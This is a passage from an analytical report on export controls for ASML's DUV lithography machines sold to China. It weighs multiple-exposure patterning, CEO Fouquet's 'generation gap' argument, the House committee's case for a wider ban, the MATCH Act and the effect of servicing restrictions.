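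Chipmakers can get around this limit by exposing the same layer several times. They split the pattern between two or more masks, the plates that carry the design, so that the lines on each mask are widely spaced. They print the first set of lines, etch it into the wafer, add a fresh light-sensitive coating and print the next set in the gaps. Heise reports that SMIC used multiple exposures to make 7-nanometer chips for Huawei.

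Each new set of lines has to land precisely between the earlier ones, or the chip may not work. This is why the 2023 Dutch rule included a limit on overlay, or alignment error. The NXT:1980i fell outside that rule because its overlay is slightly above the limit, which makes it less suitable for multiple exposures but still capable of them.

The extra exposures take machine time and create more chances for defects. The table shows the effect with invented numbers. It assumes that each exposure spoils 1% of the chips and that both factories' machines work at the same speed.

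| Invented example | One exposure per layer | Three exposures per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine layers in the chip | 10 | 10 |
| Exposures per wafer | 10 | 30 |
| Wafers the factory can process | 300 | 100 |
| Share of chips that work | 90% | 74% |
| Working chips, in full wafers | 271 | 74 |

The second factory makes just over a quarter as many working chips as the first. It could match the first by buying almost four times as many machines, if it could afford them and had enough of everything else it needed.

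The number of machines China bought therefore matters as well as their quality. The Centre thinks roughly 180 NXT:1980i machines arrived in 2024 and 2025. If they are all making mature chips, as Fouquet's explanation of the surge implied, they do little to undermine the controls. But if Chinese companies can move many of them to advanced production, the surge has weakened the controls even though ASML sold nothing that was prohibited.

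### Fouquet's case for a generation gap

Fouquet supports some limits. In a May 2026 interview reposted by AIChief, he agreed with Jensen Huang, head of the AI chip company Nvidia, that companies should keep their latest technology closer to home. He said a company could keep a technological advantage by "maintaining a generation gap" in what it sells. He said Nvidia did business without strengthening a competitor too much by selling chips a few generations old.

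He objects to going much further. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, relays remarks he made to the Financial Times that September. He accepted that governments could have legitimate reasons to restrict certain technologies. But he argued that excessive limits would leave people feeling hopeless and hurrying to develop their own technology, and that they might eventually become strong competitors.

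In October 2024 Fouquet told Bloomberg that the United States would keep pressing its allies for more limits, and asked, "What is right for Europe?" His predecessor, Wennink, was blunter, complaining that people were conducting these discussions "on the basis of ideology" instead of facts (Fortune, 2024).

Fouquet also thought China trailed American chip technology by a decade, according to Fortune's article. He later estimated the gap at 10 to 15 years for advanced chips, as Chen reports in *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*. If the gap is that wide, existing limits may already be enough.

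A generation gap between machines doesn't guarantee the same gap between the chips they make, which weakens Fouquet's argument. A chipmaker can use multiple exposures to print finer patterns on an older machine, and can make up for some of the lost output by buying more machines. Policymakers who base controls on the age of the machines would also have to consider how many China can buy.

ASML has a commercial interest in continued sales to China, but that doesn't make Fouquet's argument wrong.

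### The case for a wider ban

The House committee argued that restricting one company at a time let others build up capacity before they were restricted too. Its best examples are SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three Chinese chipmakers that it linked to Huawei. Between 2022 and 2024, all three were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the world's five largest equipment makers, including ASML, but the US government restricted them only in December 2024. The committee did not accuse any equipment maker of breaking the law.

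It also found that equipment makers outside the United States had greatly increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules for American equipment makers. To the extent that Chinese customers switched suppliers, the rules reduced American companies' sales without depriving China of equipment.

This argument doesn't depend on proving that Chinese companies stockpiled. The machines are now in China, whether they came from ASML's 2022 backlog or from orders placed in fear of a ban. The customers' motives matter for judging Fouquet's explanation of the surge, but much less for judging what China can produce.

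The committee wanted the United States and its allies to ban older immersion machines from all of China. It used the industry's own reassurances to argue for the ban, quoting Wennink, who had said that chipmakers would build the factories elsewhere if China were excluded. Fouquet made much the same point in July 2024. If they were right, a ban would cost ASML less in the long run than its current China sales suggest.

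### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2026 that would put much of this into law. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office presents the bill as a way to close "critical gaps" in the controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes a commercial aim as well, since those gaps put American equipment makers at a disadvantage.

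The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require licenses for all immersion DUV machines going to China and set a policy of denying those licenses, with an exception for existing factories there that foreign companies own and operate. It would also cut off a wider range of equipment to certain Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and to Chinese companies that make chipmaking machines.

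Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If the Netherlands didn't, the United States would claim authority over ASML's exports, on the grounds that its machines contain American parts or depend on American technology. The version that went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets the deadline at 240 days and would expire five years after becoming law.

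Under both texts, officials could extend the deadline only if they certified that this served national security "despite the risk" that China would use the delay to stockpile more equipment. But China could stockpile even without an extension. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until late May 2027, almost 14 months after its introduction. At the Centre's estimated rate of about 90 a year, China could receive about 37 more NXT:1980i machines in those 150 days alone.

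Some supporters wanted the government to act sooner. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that House committee chairman John Moolenaar wrote to the secretary of state in April, urging the administration to curb DUV shipments that ASML planned to begin that fall.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill had not become law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, says Congress expected to hold the final vote before its year-end recess.

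Negotiators had softened the rules on servicing by then, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The 150-day deadline remained.

Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia could still apply for licenses to sell the H200, which is one generation older. Congress may therefore impose something like Fouquet's generation gap on AI chips while closing most of the Chinese market for immersion machines.

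The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December.

Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, which would be most of the company's expected 2026 sales in China. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That is about half of China's expected share of revenue in 2026, so the bank may have assumed that some sales there would continue or that sales elsewhere would replace those lost.

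### Would China's own effort slow if ASML kept selling?

ASML mainly replies that a wider ban would create the competitor it is meant to hold back. Dassen told reporters in October 2026 that the act would speed up China's development of rival technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

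But the effort began long before the surge. The House committee cites a 2015 Chinese roadmap that set targets for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014. The committee argues that steep limits on sales wouldn't change these priorities, and that Chinese equipment makers may already have as much state money as they can use.

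The history of EUV also counts against ASML's argument. Having no access to EUV machines should have given China the strongest possible reason to build its own. Yet when the committee published its report in October 2025, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable EUV machine, or even a DUV one. Fouquet's own estimate of a 10- to 15-year gap suggests that years of complete exclusion did not create a serious rival.

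DUV could turn out differently because the technology is older and easier to copy. The committee noted reports that SMIC was testing a prototype DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Chinese company. That work went ahead while ASML was still selling immersion machines to China, so those sales didn't prevent it.

But continued sales might slow the next stage. A chipmaker that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers, whose experience they could use to improve their machines. Dassen's argument is more convincing about this commercial pressure than about the Chinese government's ambitions, which were already high.

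The available figures don't show how large this effect would be. Chinese companies' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment grew from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, while controls were tightening, but the growth was mainly in equipment other than lithography. Zhang quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry group, who expects domestic lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

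The MATCH Act might also slow Chinese manufacturers, because it would restrict their access to foreign components even as it brought them more customers. Optics are a particular weakness. ASML itself relies on a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, for its lenses and mirrors, and the House committee says Chinese companies have nothing of similar quality.

### Do machines lose value without service and parts?

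A ban on new sales does not cover the machines already in China, which is why the rules on servicing matter so much. The U.S. Senate text defines servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote technical support.

Losing this support would probably matter most for machines still in storage, because someone has to install and calibrate them. If CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, they may need ASML's engineers throughout that time. A company that bought early to avoid a sales ban could be left with expensive equipment that it can't put into production.

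A machine already in use would lose value more slowly, because Chinese engineers could handle some repairs and companies could store spare parts or take them from other machines. But without calibration and replacement parts, the machine would tend to become less accurate, and accuracy matters most when chipmakers use multiple exposures. A cutoff might therefore harm advanced production sooner than mature production, even when both use the same model of machine.

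Nobody has tested on a large scale how long ASML's Chinese customers could manage without its support. The United States already forbids Americans to service equipment in China's advanced factories without a license, but the House committee says no ally has a comparable restriction on all tools and services. ASML's service income in China shows only that customers there pay heavily for that support.

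Under the softer rule in the defense bill, the answer depends on how American officials decide license applications. Machines bought before the ban will keep much of their value if officials approve most applications. If they refuse most of them, the surge will have given China less lasting capacity than the number of machines suggests.

Refusing service would also use up an advantage that lasts only while China needs ASML. The committee believes Chinese companies will almost certainly drop their foreign suppliers once they can, which is a reason to act while the machines still need foreign support. But if Fouquet is right that a cutoff would make China develop replacements faster, acting now would also let Chinese companies drop those suppliers sooner.
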